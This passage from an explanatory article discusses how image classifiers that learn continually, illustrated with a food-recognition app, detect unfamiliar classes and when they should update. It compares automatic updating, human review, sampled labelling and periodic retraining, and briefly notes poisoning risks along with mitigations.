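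Unknown classes that resemble known ones reduced accuracy less. On CIFAR-10, Tent reached 87.9% with no unknown images, 87.2% with unknown images from CIFAR-100 and 85.3% with unknown images of house numbers. Photos of khachapuri in dim light may still help the app adapt to dim light. But similar classes are the hardest to detect. Hu and colleagues' method, UAPA, reached an AUROC of 96.2 when the unknown images were house numbers, but only 64.3 when they came from held-out CIFAR classes. In the second test, it still raised accuracy on known classes from 66.8% to 74.5%. An app could get better at recognising ramen while continuing to mistake khachapuri for pizza.

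Li and Shelhamer also replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, so that all the probabilities can be low at once. The change raised Tent's AUROC from 70.0 to 83.0 in the first test in the table, with almost no loss of accuracy. In a test with cartoons, sculptures and other artistic versions of familiar objects, the same change raised AUROC by 5 points but lowered accuracy from 41.0% to 33.3%.

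### Do large pre-trained models remove the problem?

A model trained on captioned photos from the web may already have seen thousands of pictures of khachapuri, even if the app's menu of dishes doesn't include it. Some detectors use what the model learned from those pictures. *LLM meets Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot One-Class Classification* (2024) describes ZOC, which gets a language model to suggest names for unfamiliar classes and compares the image with them. This should work better for khachapuri than for a regional dish that hardly appears online.

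But pre-training doesn't supply a threshold. The same paper notes that most detection methods assume a validation set or are evaluated with measures, such as AUROC, that don't require a threshold. A more advanced architecture doesn't guarantee good detection either. On corrupted TinyImageNet images, UAPA's AUROC was 67.5 with a ResNet-50 and 52.9 with a fine-tuned vision transformer, which is close to chance.

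The COUQ experiments allow a rough check of whether overlap between pre-training data and supposedly new classes makes detection look too easy, as it may have done for incDFM. Of the five datasets, only CIFAR-100 overlaps with the backbones' pre-training data. With ResNet50 and no labels, COUQ's AUROC was 81.5 on CIFAR-100, lower than its average of 87.3 on the other datasets. But switching to either vision transformer lowered that average by 12 to 14 points and changed the CIFAR-100 result by less than one. Perhaps all three backbones had learned good features for the kinds of objects in CIFAR-100, but one overlapping dataset isn't enough to tell.

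Evidence on vision-language models that repeatedly learn from mixed pools still seems scarce. These models may well make it easier to name a new dish, but the app would still have to decide which of 1,000 photos to trust as training data.

### When should the model update?

Automatic updating is the fastest policy and needs no human time. It makes most sense when new classes are common, old classes are stable and a bad update is easy to undo. Controlling the share of old-class samples among the flagged ones, as Bates and colleagues do, makes it safer. But a 10% limit could allow either seven scattered errors or seven similar, dim photos of ramen, and the similar photos are more likely to produce a false class.

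Automatic updating also gives anyone who can upload photos some influence over the model. If ten similar photos are enough to create a class, a single user can deliberately create one by uploading ten screenshots. An attacker might also upload pictures that gradually change from pizza to something else, so that the app accepts each one as pizza and its description of pizza shifts a little further each time. Limiting how much any one user can contribute would make both attacks harder.

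The risk is greater in intrusion detection, where attackers have a strong reason to mislead the system. ACORN-IDS groups unlabelled traffic into clusters and treats a whole cluster as normal if it contains even one verified normal sample. An attacker who imitates normal traffic closely enough could get attacks labelled as normal during training. The system limits the damage by fitting its final description of normal traffic only to verified data. However, Fuhrman and colleagues don't test it against deliberately misleading traffic.

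Holding flagged samples for review prevents most of these updates. In the opening example, a reviewer who checks 185 photos can remove all 90 old ones. With 20 new photos in the pool, the reviewer must check 117 photos to find 19. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) warns that frequent false alarms cause alert fatigue and erode trust, so review works best with a strict threshold. Showing the reviewer a few photos from each group of similar ones would save time if each group contains mostly one class.

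Asking for a few labels takes less work than a full review, and it can separate drift from novelty, because a person will label a dim photo of ramen as ramen. But COUQ requests labels only for samples it scores as likely to be new. If the app classifies khachapuri as pizza with high confidence, nobody checks those photos. Labelling some unflagged photos at random would catch widespread errors but could miss rare ones. If 50 random photos contain no new dishes, up to about 6% of the unflagged photos could still show them. Users can also give wrong labels, sometimes on purpose.

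Periodic retraining on all stored data avoids much of the damage from continual updates. In the benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, a model retrained this way kept nearly the same AUROC however many tasks the classes were split into. Developers can also remove bad labels before retraining and test the new version on known dishes before release. However, retraining requires computing time and storage for old photos, which privacy rules may not allow the app to keep. Khachapuri also remains unknown to the model for weeks or months, until the next retraining.

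For most applications with rare new classes, the safest approach is probably to combine automatic detection with human review. The app can flag and group photos automatically, but a person names each group before the model trains on it, and the previous version stays available in case the new one gets worse at recognising ramen. Fully automatic learning is easier to justify for a photo album, where a duplicate ramen album is a nuisance, than for an intrusion detector, which might learn to accept an attack.
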